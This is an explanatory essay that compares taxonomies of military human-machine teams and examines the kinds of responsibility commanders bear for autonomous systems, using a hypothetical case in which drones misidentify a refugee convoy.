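# Human-machine teaming taxonomies and the responsibility of commanders for autonomous systems

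## Human-machine teams, commanders and the kinds of responsibility

A human-machine team is a group of at least one person and at least one machine that communicate in both directions and work towards a shared goal. Armed forces are building or planning such teams for many purposes. A pilot may fly with uncrewed aircraft that scout ahead, an infantry platoon may patrol with an armed robot, and headquarters staff may plan an operation with software. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, links this interest to wars such as the one in Ukraine, which use up equipment quickly. Armies therefore want large numbers of cheap machines, and they want those machines to keep working when communications fail. But AI still breaks down in surprising ways, which is a practical reason to keep people close to it.

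Researchers have drawn up taxonomies that classify human-machine teams by stated dimensions, such as who leads or what the people delegate, so that anyone can compare two teams. The subject matters beyond engineering because a team can do harm that none of its human members intended. Somebody then has to explain what happened, even if nobody on the scene understands how the machine works. A commander has authority over the mission and the duty to answer for it. Lawyers, philosophers and soldiers disagree about whether the commander must also answer for the machine, and on what conditions. Some of that disagreement is about facts and law, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same few words for different things.

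### A convoy of refugees

*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022), a legal article on blame in human-machine teams, describes a case in which a pilot flies an attack aircraft with the help of uncrewed drones that carry sensors. The drones assess the vehicles of a convoy as legitimate military targets, and the pilot relies on that assessment and attacks. An investigation later reveals that the convoy contained fleeing refugees and that the drones had misinterpreted their sensor data.

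Walker-Munro and Assaad modelled the drones in their hypothetical case on Loyal Wingman, a Royal Australian Air Force project for uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed ones. Nobody in the case acts with malice. They class the incident as something like human error and compare it to the 2015 American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. They also remark that the pilot might have averted the deaths by looking at the target instead of relying on the drones, as air forces required of some earlier crews. The British "Dambusters" of the Second World War, for example, were not allowed to drop their bombs until the dams were in sight. The case does not specify whether this pilot could have seen the vehicles.

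The published case includes no commander, so suppose we add an officer who authorised the mission on which the pilot and the drones flew but took no part in the attack. The officer's responsibility will depend heavily on what he or she knew about the drones and their failings, which is also left open.

### What makes a team

Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), from the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre, describes human-machine teams as the "effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems", with the aim of outperforming an opponent. This definition is thin because it gives the components and the purpose without explaining what effective integration involves. The note's lexicon has entries for automated and autonomous systems but none for a team.

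Walker-Munro and Assaad also cite what they call the Australian Army's definition, in which soldiers and autonomous or robotic systems form a team to achieve "tactical outputs that neither machines nor people could deliver independently". The quoted words are actually from Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), whose paper for the Army's research centre, *From Tools to Teammates*, draws on interviews with 17 serving officers. They offer the phrase as a summary of how people broadly understand the term, and say that a precise definition is still lacking. Their paper also carries a notice that its views are not necessarily official policy.

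The Australian wording does add a requirement that the team achieve something its members could not achieve apart. Madni and Madni (2018) proposed an academic definition with much the same requirement, to which Walker-Munro and Assaad object using the example of driving. A person can drive a car alone, and increasingly so can a machine, so a person and a machine who shared the driving would not count as a team, however closely they worked together. Walker-Munro and Assaad are also dissatisfied with a looser academic definition, in which the members draw on each other's strengths and work around each other's limits in pursuit of shared goals. A missile-carrying drone and the operator who monitors it from another country share a goal, but "supervision" seems to describe their relationship better than "teaming".

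Walker-Munro and Assaad see two-way communication as the common element in these definitions, and they build their own definition on it. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a joint study by a British and an American think tank, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) show how this separates a team from a tool. A team, they say, needs a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, operators who send a drone into contested airspace under particular rules of engagement limit what it does, and when the drone classifies a target without help, its output changes what they do next. An artillery piece is a tool because its crew know what it can do and can predict the result, and it produces no information of its own that they have to take into account.

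The test is not clear-cut, because a radar screen also changes what its operator does. Arguably the drone differs in that it supplies a conclusion, for instance that these vehicles are military, while radar leaves the operator to interpret a trace.

Rickli and colleagues require much more than this. They adopt a definition by Berretta and colleagues (2023), under which team members adapt their roles as they go, share their intentions and build a common mental picture of the task. They object that the British wording would cover a drone whose operator drops a payload on whatever its image-recognition software has found, which they consider only an advanced tool. The drone is probably a teammate by Kaushal and colleagues' test, because the operator and the drone each alter what the other does.

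The convoy case also involves a team on the two-way test, but probably not on the stricter one. Walker-Munro and Assaad describe only the drones' reports to the pilot, so passing the two-way test depends on assuming that the pilot also directs the drones. The case probably fails the stricter test because Rickli and colleagues place the loyal-wingman concept close to teaming but short of it. The two-way test is more useful for questions of responsibility. A gunner who fires a shell has done all the reasoning about the target, but a pilot who receives the message that a convoy is military has not. Walker-Munro and Assaad point out that it then becomes hard to tell which member of the team made the decision. This difficulty arises even with quite simple software that doesn't share a mental picture with anyone.

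### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Writers also disagree about when a machine stops being automated and becomes autonomous. In the British lexicon, an automated system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses its own course of action. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. This definition of autonomy is very demanding, which allowed the UK Ministry of Defence to state that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons while accepting that Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun system, was very highly automated. In its briefing *Shifting definitions* (2018), the weapons campaign group Article 36 welcomed signs in the concept note that the ministry was becoming more flexible.

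The note's annex acknowledges that no agreed boundary exists. Engineers may call a machine autonomous if it runs for a long time without oversight, which can describe even a landmine. In ethical debate, people tend to reserve the word for things with agency, which the ministry believes no present machine has. The note also cites Nevada, where legislators defined an autonomous car as one that substitutes AI for human decisions, found that the definition covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and quickly repealed the law. The ministry suggests treating autonomy as a matter of degree that can vary between a machine's functions. That seems wise, because the convoy drones fit neither entry in the lexicon. If their software learned to recognise vehicles from examples, it does not follow rules that a pilot could read to predict its behaviour, and it does not need to understand anyone's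 intent.

US policy, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapons by function. Joseph Chapa, who teaches at the US Marine Command and Staff College, quotes the definition in the magazine *Providence*: an autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. The convoy case therefore involves no autonomous weapon, because the pilot carried out the attack. The drones acted as a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve.

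The American definition does not bind other countries, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American wording is not fixed either. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

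Another common set of terms places a person "in the loop" if the machine waits for approval before it acts, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the person can neither approve the action nor stop it. Chapa thinks these phrases muddle more than they clarify, and his example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which decisions the loop covers. The pilot is in it if it includes the decision to release the missile, but not if it covers only the interception.

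The convoy case has at least three loops. Nobody took part in classifying the vehicles. The pilot took part in the decision to attack them, and the commander in the decision to fly the mission. A military spokesman could therefore truthfully say that a human was in the loop, even though no human had judged whether the vehicles were military.

Chapa adds that American officials often reassure audiences by promising a human in the loop, although US policy makes that promise only for nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". He also objects that thinking in terms of a "human in the loop" means taking the machine's task as given and then looking for a place to put the person. He would rather define the human task first and then ask where a machine can help.

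### Command, control and the operator

Neads and colleagues distinguish command from control, though soldiers usually say the two together. Command is an officer's lawful authority over forces by virtue of rank or appointment. Control means carrying out orders by managing what those forces do. Commanders hold the authority, while operators exercise some of the control by working a particular system. One person can fill both roles, as when a platoon leader personally steers the platoon's robot, but the duties differ. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that the American directive places a duty of care on the people who authorise or direct the use of such weapons as well as on those who operate them.

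New technology is widening the separation between command and control. Neads and colleagues describe an Australian plan for "agile control", in which the authority to manage a tactical situation passes to whichever unit is best placed, or even to a software agent, while the commander keeps the authority to set direction. The British concept note likewise treats uncrewed systems as a pool that many operators can draw on. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room may, with permission, briefly borrow the camera of a complex aircraft but has no means of flying it. A drone might therefore change operators several times during a single mission while remaining under the same commander. This is one reason why people who want a single, findable person to answer for a machine tend to look to the commander.

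In the convoy case, the pilot was the operator and the added officer was the commander. The commander had authority over the mission but did not control the drones, while the pilot had some control over them but did not decide that the mission should take place.

### Five kinds of responsibility

"The commander is responsible" can mean at least five things.

Calling the commander responsible may mean only that the commander was among the causes of the harm. Anything that helped cause an event is causally responsible for it, so the drones' misreading is too, as haze over the road would be. Causal responsibility doesn't imply fault. Walker-Munro and Assaad recall the death of Kenji Urada, who was servicing an automated hydraulic arm in 1981 when the arm, which was still powered on, knocked him into another machine. The arm caused his death, but the blame went to the human side for a breach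 of safety rules, and nobody faced charges.

Command accountability is a commander's military duty to answer to superiors for everything that happens under the command, whether or not the commander is to blame. A ship's captain who is asleep when the ship runs aground must still account for the grounding, and may lose the command as a result. The duty comes with the post, and superiors can enforce it without showing that the captain did anything wrong.

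Moral blame does need a fault. Walker-Munro and Assaad take a common test for it from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, under which the person must have known the relevant facts, been free to decide, and had a suitable alternative. In 2004, Matthias doubted that people could always meet such conditions where machines learn for themselves. The term "responsibility gap", for a harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for, comes from his paper.

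Courts decide criminal liability. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious crimes, must usually prove a guilty state of mind. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The doctrine's name makes it easy to confuse with command accountability, which covers far more and has far milder consequences. Victims can also seek compensation under civil law, where the standard of proof is lower and negligence is often enough.

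Finally, state responsibility falls on the country rather than on any individual, because international law treats the conduct of a country's armed forces as the country's own. If the attack on the convoy broke international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, the state is responsible for the breach and may owe reparation. This can be true even if no court could convict anyone who took part.

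Arguments about autonomous systems often confuse these kinds of responsibility. Even if the commander of the convoy mission committed no crime, the commander may still owe superiors an account. An officer may also say "I take full responsibility" to mean that he will answer questions, while the families of the dead hear an admission of guilt.

### Two senses of "black box"

The phrase "black box" causes similar trouble. In its technical sense, it describes a system whose users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Suppose the convoy drones used a large neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until it labels its training images correctly. The pilot could see the camera picture and the label "military vehicle", and an engineer could print out every number, but neither could say why the picture received that label. This kind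 of opacity depends on both the system and its users, and it comes in degrees.

In the other sense, the black box is a habit of investigators. They establish that the drones misread their data, write down "the machine did it", and close the file. They can do this even with a perfectly transparent machine. If the drones had followed a printed rule that every column of more than ten trucks is military, an official could still blame the drones and never ask who wrote the rule.

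Even if investigators cannot trace how the drones reached their label, they can still find out who tested the drones, on what kinds of vehicle, and whether the results reached the commander. They can also ask what limits the commander set on the mission, and whether the pilot had the time and the means to look at the road. Technical opacity may make some of the answers less damning, because a commander who read every test report might still have had no way of knowing that the drones would mislabel this convoy on this road.

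## How taxonomies describe a team: from one scale to several dimensions

Before asking who was at fault for the attack on the convoy, an investigator needs to know which tasks the drones performed, which fell to the pilot, and who could have intervened. Taxonomies provide standard terms for describing this, although they were built mainly for designing or testing machines. The oldest place a whole system at one point on a scale from manual to automatic. Later ones rate several dimensions separately, because differences that are lost in a single rating become important when something goes wrong.

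### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, including the vehicles' manipulator arms and sensors. Nobody could build a fully autonomous undersea robot at the time, so the practical question was how much of the operator's work to hand to a computer. They set out ten levels, which became the best-known scale in the field. Later writers usually quote a tidied version, which runs roughly as follows:

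1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
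9. The computer acts, and its own program settles whether the person hears about it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

From level 1 to level 5, the computer contributes more and more to the choice, but the person still makes it. At level 6, the computer acts unless somebody stops it in time. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. This difference matters because a commander can't investigate or correct an action that nobody reported.

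A single level of autonomy describes a machine poorly when the machine does several jobs. For example, software on one air-defence console might find aircraft and label them hostile or friendly, leaving an officer to decide whether to fire. On another console, the officer might identify each aircraft, and the machine would then choose a weapon, aim it and fire. Someone rating both on one scale might put them near the middle. Yet the first console could lead its officer to shoot down an airliner by labelling it hostile, while the main danger of the second is that it fires before an officer who has doubts can cancel.

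In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this by rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The labelling console scores high on analysis and low on action, and the reverse is true of the firing console. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and his colleagues argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and they wanted designers to judge each choice first by its effect on the people involved.

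Both schemes describe only the division of work. Concluding that an officer must answer for an action because they approved it requires the further premise that whoever approves an action is responsible for the facts they relied on. Most people would accept this premise for an officer who identified the aircraft personally, but it is harder to accept for one who saw only a label.

### Independence, mission and surroundings

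From 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored a working group of government agencies, which contractors later joined, to agree on terms and measurements for specifying and testing unmanned systems. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) present the results of 17 workshops in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. They use a washing machine to show that working without human help isn't enough to make a system highly autonomous. The machine completes a whole wash cycle on its own, but its job is simple and its surroundings hardly change.

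ALFUS has three axes. Human independence covers how much of the sensing, planning and deciding the machine does for itself. Mission complexity includes time limits, precision and how much collaboration the task demands. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, radio interference and moving objects. The score for each axis is a weighted average of its own set of measurements, such as the percentage of the mission that the on-board processors plan and execute.

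Evaluators could average the three scores into one figure again, but Huang and colleagues think this would probably oversimplify. For example, suppose the axes run from 0 to 10 and carry equal weight. A drone that scores 9 for independence, 3 for its mission and 3 for its environment averages 5, and so does one that scores 3, 6 and 6. The first works alone on easy jobs and the second needs a lot of help with fairly hard ones, so an officer would want to supervise them quite differently.

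ALFUS comes closer than the earlier schemes to providing evidence an investigator could use. Huang and colleagues postulate that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and what the system has. Suppose testers had rated the convoy drones for open desert with little traffic, and the commander sent them over a crowded road. The gap would have been documented before take-off. To blame the commander, an investigator would still need a rule forbidding commanders to use a system beyond its rating, and evidence that this commander knew the rating.

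The framework does not supply the rule. It lists the authority hierarchy and the rules of engagement only among the things that make a mission complex, along with time pressure and adversaries. It also describes the measurement of human independence as an open issue, so a commander could reasonably question how much a particular score meant. Because its definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles and anything with an operator aboard, testers could use ALFUS to rate the drones in the convoy case but not the pilot's aircraft or any missile the pilot fired.

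### The case against levels

The most direct criticism of "levels of autonomy" came from a Defense Science Board task force that advised the US Secretary of Defense. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), reviewed many studies of these levels that the Department of Defense had paid for, and recommended that the department abandon the idea.

A major argument against a single scale is that a mission consists of many functions, several of which run at the same time, and that people and computers can share each function differently. A drone may fly itself from point to point, wait for permission before it follows a vehicle, and leave a person to interpret the pictures. It is then at several levels at once, and the division of work may change when it flies back. Specifying that a drone shall operate "at level 6" therefore doesn't settle who does what at any given moment.

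The task force also thought that planners had misread Sheridan. They had treated his vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a particular time as a series of levels for developers to reach. It argued that this shifted money towards clever machine functions and away from the combined performance of people and machines. The resulting designs were brittle, working in expected conditions but failing in others, and extra staff were needed to fill the gaps. This criticism rests more on the judgement of experienced reviewers than on any measured comparison, and it applies more to how planners used the scale than to the scale itself.

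The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers examine a system at each echelon, in each phase of the mission, and in terms of its trade-offs. The echelons run from the operator of a vehicle or sensor through the team leader to the mission commander. Phases matter because a computer may do most of the work during take-off and little when plans change. Every design also involves trade-offs, such as between efficient performance in expected conditions and the ability to cope with surprises, and designers should make these explicit.

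The echelon view includes the mission commander, whom the earlier scales left out. The commander's functions include understanding the overall situation, planning, and dealing with contingencies. The task force added that commanders often do not understand the trade-offs of using autonomy in a mission, although they have to manage the consequences. Before launch, planning may include setting what authority can be delegated and what limits apply to the machine's actions. An officer does much the same for human subordinates under mission command, setting the purpose and limits but leaving the method open.

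One of the task force's five trade-offs is called "Responsibility", but it concerns the balance between short-term and long-term goals. When the task force writes of dividing "responsibilities" between human and computer, it means tasks. Neither use of the word establishes who is accountable for the outcome. An argument that the convoy commander is accountable would need the added premise that whoever sets the limits of delegation is accountable for what happens within them. The task force does warn that unexamined trade-offs can lead to avoidable collateral damage and to failures blamed on "human error", which suggests that investigators should also look at the designers.

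The task force also told commanders that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and that people supervise every system to some degree. This is true only if "supervise" is read broadly. The task force pointed out that designers build limits into software, but a limit written two years before a mission is very different from supervision by an officer who watches the mission and can call it off.

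### Interdependence analysis

In 2014, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed a practical alternative to levels, called interdependence analysis, as part of an approach they call coactive design. Designers use it to work out what team members need from one another while they do a task, whereas a scale of levels leads designers to consider how much of the task the machine can take over.

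The designer first breaks the task into small steps and lists the capacities each step requires. For each step, the designer rates whether each possible performer can do it alone reliably, can do it alone but not reliably, can contribute only with help, or cannot do it. The designer also rates whether the other team members' help is necessary, would make the step more reliable, would make it more efficient, or is unavailable. The resulting table shows where members must depend on each other and where doing so would be useful even though one of them might manage alone.

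The designer derives three kinds of requirement from the table. Observability means a member can see the relevant parts of another's status and knowledge. Predictability means members can foresee each other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means members can influence each other's actions.

One step is to judge whether the vehicles in the convoy are military. A drone can do this alone but not reliably, and a pilot who looks at the road might make the judgment more reliable. Under the analysis, the pilot would then need a display that shows the drone's picture and its confidence as well as its label, knowledge of the conditions in which the drones tend to misread their data, and a way to send one back for a closer look. On a scale of levels, the same aircraft could receive the same number with all of these features or none of them.

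Like the levels, the method is a design tool and does not determine who is responsible for a bad result. But its three requirements are relevant to Matthias's conditions for moral blame. A pilot who cannot observe the basis of a label may well lack the relevant facts, and one who cannot redirect a drone has fewer alternatives. Getting from design to responsibility would require the premise that people are responsible for a machine to the extent that they could observe, predict and direct it. This premise would excuse a pilot whose cockpit displayed only labels, but it might not excuse whoever chose to buy that cockpit. Team design patterns, which are reusable plans for dividing work between people and machines, belong to the same family of methods.

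### Three meanings of autonomy

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) applied the Defense Science Board's rejection of levels to weapons. They argue that people use the word "autonomy" for three separate things: the relationship between the machine and its human controller (described as "in", "on" or "out of the loop"), the machine's complexity (from a trip wire through rule-based software to a system that learns), and the type of decision the machine makes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems* also treats autonomy as three-dimensional.

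The dimensions vary independently, as Scharre and Horowitz show by comparing a landmine with a toaster. Both use simple mechanical switches and work without a human once somebody has set them, but a landmine can do far more harm when something goes wrong. They conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. The tasks they list for the use of force include acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, cueing them for attack, selecting and prioritising them, aiming, choosing when to fire, homing in and detonating.

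Separating complexity from control also helps with the black-box problem. A landmine is easy to understand, but nobody controls it after it is in the ground. A neural network that sorts photographs for an analyst may be impossible to follow, while the analyst keeps full control over what happens next. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other, though people who argue about opaque weapons often assume that opacity and lack of control always occur together.

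Scharre and Horowitz say that they want to clarify the terms first and do not examine legal and moral issues in detail. Their scheme can identify the task in which a failure occurred, but a legal or moral judgement about that failure requires a further premise, such as that a person must always answer for the identification of a target.

### Crews and larger teams

All these schemes deal mainly with a machine and its supervisor, although the Defense Science Board did distinguish several kinds of user. In 2020, researchers funded by the US Army Research Laboratory presented a taxonomy for the crews of the Army's planned combat vehicles, in which several soldiers would work with software agents. They thought the earlier taxonomies did not capture the teamwork of a military crew. They interviewed experts, reviewed manuals and earlier research, and analysed the crews' tasks. Their taxonomy has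 three categories (task, team composition and communication), each with several dimensions. It includes communication between team members, whereas the ten levels covered only what the computer tells its operator. A crew's leader would be responsible for what its software agents do only if we also assume that leadership of a crew extends to its software.

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) describes human-machine teams for officials who test equipment for the US Department of Defense. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues count a machine as a teammate if it pursues the same goal as the people, affects the current situation and coordinates its actions with theirs. By this definition, a person and a robot who search separate halves of a disaster zone without coordinating are not a team. The paper also describes a rescue in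 which a drone finds survivors, a robot carries them out and a medic treats them. Machines in such teams, it notes, may set themselves tasks or implicitly give tasks to people. For example, which survivor the drone finds may determine whom the medic treats next.

Wojton and colleagues mainly argue that testers cannot predict how a team will perform from what they know about its members, so they must measure the team itself. The measures they propose include the command relationships within the team and whether its members know their roles. They also warn that successful missions do not prove a team sound. Suppose that the convoy drones had often mislabelled civilian trucks on earlier flights, and that the pilots had caught each mistake by checking visually. The commander would have seen a spotless record until the first time a pilot could not check. Wojton and colleagues do not say who should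 answer for a failure that proper testing would have revealed. Answering that question would require a premise about who has a duty to test, or to ask for the results.

The University of Michigan led the most detailed attempt at a general scheme. An earlier version, *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming* by Chung, Holder and colleagues, adapted a classification of human teams and applied its nine dimensions to 25 testbeds, the simulated tasks on which researchers try out teams. The larger study appeared in *Human Factors* in 2025, and Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* lists its ten attributes. They cover the number of people and machines, how far members depend on each other, whether their roles differ, how leadership works, who may lead, the pattern, direction and medium of communication, where members are, and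 how long the team lasts.

The earlier scheme had a dimension called "authority differentiation", which in research on human teams means how far the power to decide rests with particular members rather than the whole group. The list of ten has no attribute of that name. It has one for whether people or machines take leadership roles, and it describes leadership in terms of functions such as aligning the team's goals. This change matters for commanders because a team member with no authority to give orders can perform those functions while a commander holds that authority.

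### What researchers have tested

The Michigan-led team used its attributes to classify 103 testbeds from 235 studies. In 58 (56.3%), one person worked with one machine. Only eight (7.8%) had several people and several machines, so the remaining 37 must have had one person with several machines or several people with one machine. Humans led in most testbeds, and only two allowed either the human or the machine to lead. The dynamics within teams stayed the same over time.

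Commanders would mostly be responsible for the kind of team that is rarest among the testbeds. A company with a dozen drones has many people and many machines, its membership changes with casualties and breakdowns, and control of a drone may pass between operators during a mission. Eight testbeds are a small base for claims about how such a company behaves, and simulated tasks can reproduce only some of its difficulties. The percentages count testbeds, and several studies may share one, so they do not measure the share of all experiments that used larger teams.

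Findings about pairs may not carry over to larger teams. *A Systematic Literature Review on Human-Agent Teaming with Insights into Multi-Agent Interactions* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that teams with one artificial agent had weaker teamwork than all-human teams and mixed performance. Teams with several agents did better at allocating tasks and managing workload and held up better when the stakes were high, though trust remained a weak point. Another review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, cites findings of lower trust, weaker shared understanding and coordination problems in teams that include AI.

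So not everything gets harder as a team grows beyond a pair, but an officer who wants to know how often a pilot with four drones will accept a wrong label cannot safely take the figure from an experiment with one person and one machine. We also learn little from the two-testbed count about machines that take over leadership in combat, though a commander who permitted this would especially need that evidence.

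### The schemes side by side

None of the schemes determines who is responsible for an outcome. For each scheme, the right-hand column gives a premise from morality, law or military rules that would connect its description to a responsible person. People can accept the description but reject the premise.

| Scheme | What users of the scheme describe | What it added | A premise that would link it to responsibility |
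|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | How far a computer chooses, acts and reports | A shared scale | Whoever approves an action, or fails to veto it, answers for it |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 | Automation of four functions | Separate ratings for analysis and action | Some person answers for errors in each automated function |
| ALFUS, 2007 | Independence, mission and environment | The difficulty of the job | Commanders must not send a system beyond its known rating |
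| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Echelons, mission phases and trade-offs | A place for the commander | Whoever sets the limits of delegation answers for what happens inside them |
| Interdependence analysis, 2014 | What members need from each other at each step | Observability, predictability and directability | People answer to the extent that they could observe, predict and direct |
| Scharre and Horowitz, 2015 | Control, complexity and type of decision | A list of the tasks in an attack | Certain tasks always require an answerable person |
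| Combat-vehicle taxonomy, 2020 | Task, team composition and communication | The crew as the thing to describe | A crew's leader answers for its software agents |
| Wojton and colleagues, 2021 | Capability, interaction and performance | Tests of the team itself | Whoever has the duty to test answers for faults that tests would reveal |
| Michigan attributes, 2025 | Ten features of structure and communication | A basis for comparing many studies | The leader answers for every member, including machines |

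### Coding the convoy

Under Scharre and Horowitz's scheme, the drones acquired the vehicles and identified them as military, and presumably tracked them and cued them for attack. The pilot selected the target and chose when to fire, and so was in the loop for both tasks. For identification, the pilot was out of the loop if the cockpit displayed only the drones' final label, and arguably on the loop if it showed live pictures and let the pilot correct the drones. Whether a human or the machine handled aiming, homing and detonation depends on the weapon, which the case does not specify. The complexity of the drones' software is also unknown.

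Under this coding, the error occurred in identification, but the American definition of an autonomous weapon is based on selection and engagement. A rule that applied only to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the task that failed.

The Michigan attributes give a broader picture. The table includes the commander whom the published case leaves out.

| Attribute | The convoy team | What the case leaves open |
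|---|---|---|
| Team composition | One pilot and several drones, plus a commander | How many drones |
| Task interdependence | The pilot depends on the drones to identify targets | Whether the drones need anything from the pilot |
| Role structure | Drones sense and assess; the pilot attacks | Whether the pilot also had a duty to check |
| Leadership structure | The pilot leads in the air; the commander is an external manager | Whether the commander could intervene |
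| Leadership role assignment | Humans only | Whether the drones' reports steered the mission in practice |
| Communication structure | The drones report to the pilot | Whether the drones pool their data |
| Communication direction | Drones to pilot, and by assumption pilot to drones | What passed between pilot and commander |
| Communication medium | Presumably a data link and a cockpit display | Whether the display included pictures or confidence |
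| Physical distribution | Separate aircraft, with the commander elsewhere | Whether the pilot could see the road |
| Team life span | At least one mission | Whether the pilot had flown with these drones before |

Every entry in the middle column would be the same if the vehicles had been tanks. The entries would also be the same whether the commander had read and ignored test reports about mislabelled trucks, or had read reports in which the drones performed perfectly. Most people would blame the commander who ignored the reports far more, so two cases with the same coding can deserve different verdicts.

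How much an investigator must add depends on the kind of responsibility. Command accountability requires very little, only establishing who held command. The Michigan entry for an external manager identifies the right person but does not prove that this manager had lawful authority. Moral blame requires the facts in the right-hand column and others, above all what the commander knew about the drones' errors and whether there was a safer way to carry out the mission.

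The choice of premise can also change who is found responsible. If responsibility falls on whoever approves an attack, the coding points to the pilot. If it falls on whoever sets the limits of delegation, the coding points to the commander, assuming that the commander decided how far the pilot could rely on the drones. If it falls on whoever controlled the task that failed, the coding may point to nobody in the team, because neither the pilot nor the commander took part in identifying the vehicles.

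## The view that commanders answer for every weapon they use

Many officers would reject the idea that nobody could be responsible for a failure. In their view, the commander answers for the whole mission, regardless of which member of the team controlled the task that failed. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* says that armed forces commonly hold whoever has "command authority" responsible, whether a human, a machine or a team of both carried out the order.

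James Kraska of the US Naval War College defends this position for AI weapons in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (*International Law Studies*, vol. 97, 2021). He rejects the concern that people will cease to be accountable for decisions in war as machines identify, track and select more of the targets.

### Kraska's argument

The argument comes down to four steps:

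1. A commander is directly and individually accountable for all the means and methods of warfare that the command employs.
2. An AI weapon system is a means of warfare.
3. The commander is therefore accountable for the AI weapon system.
4. A gap would exist only if nobody were accountable, so there is no gap.

Kraska bases the first step on the nature of military duty. Commanders answer to their military and civilian superiors for how they organise their forces and which weapons and tactics they use. This duty includes the legal obligation to comply with international humanitarian law, and superiors can enforce it through political, institutional and legal sanctions. Criminal command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot commit one. In Kraska's view, however, commanders answer directly for their own decision to use the weapon, so its lack of a guilty mind does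 not matter.

A critic of the second step could say that a weapon which picks its own targets is no longer a mere means, but history supports Kraska. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, traces such weapons back to 1943, when American forces first used the "Fido" torpedo, which listened for German submarines and steered towards them. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 was more autonomous. Once a crew had anchored it to the ocean floor and switched it on, it could detect a submarine, classify it as hostile and release a torpedo without human involvement. Even so, a navy that laid CAPTOR mines could hardly have denied responsibility for what they sank.

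These weapons attacked only a narrow range of targets, though. CAPTOR ignored surface ships and waited for a particular type of sound in deep water, where there were no civilians. Its record shows that officers can sensibly answer for a weapon that chooses its own target if they have a good idea of what it will choose. That record is weaker evidence about software that sorts vehicles on a busy road. But the first step of Kraska's argument makes no exception for unpredictable weapons, so the argument doesn't depend on the comparison.

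### Delegating authority and keeping responsibility

Soldiers often express the same idea in the maxim that you can delegate authority but not responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, opens with a version by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme. He was testifying to Congress about radiation safety in 1961.

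When a ship's captain hands the watch to a lieutenant, the lieutenant gains the authority to steer the ship and owes the captain a duty to steer it well, but the captain's duty to the admiral does not change. Delegation makes a second person responsible without releasing the first. If the captain hands the steering to a computer instead, the computer takes on no duty, so only the captain's remains.

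The maxim has consequences for careers. Superiors can relieve officers of command for loss of confidence, without a trial or proof of a crime. They can also issue a written reprimand, which stays on an officer's record and often ends any chance of promotion. In 2017, the US Navy relieved the captain of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald*, who had been in his cabin when the ship collided with a container ship and seven sailors died. The Navy later dropped its criminal charges against him, but the Navy Secretary issued a letter of censure.

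Lawyers who write about autonomous weapons tend to focus on criminal trials. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the importance of administrative accountability "overlooked". Administrative accountability can reach people whom prosecutors cannot, because it does not require a guilty mind.

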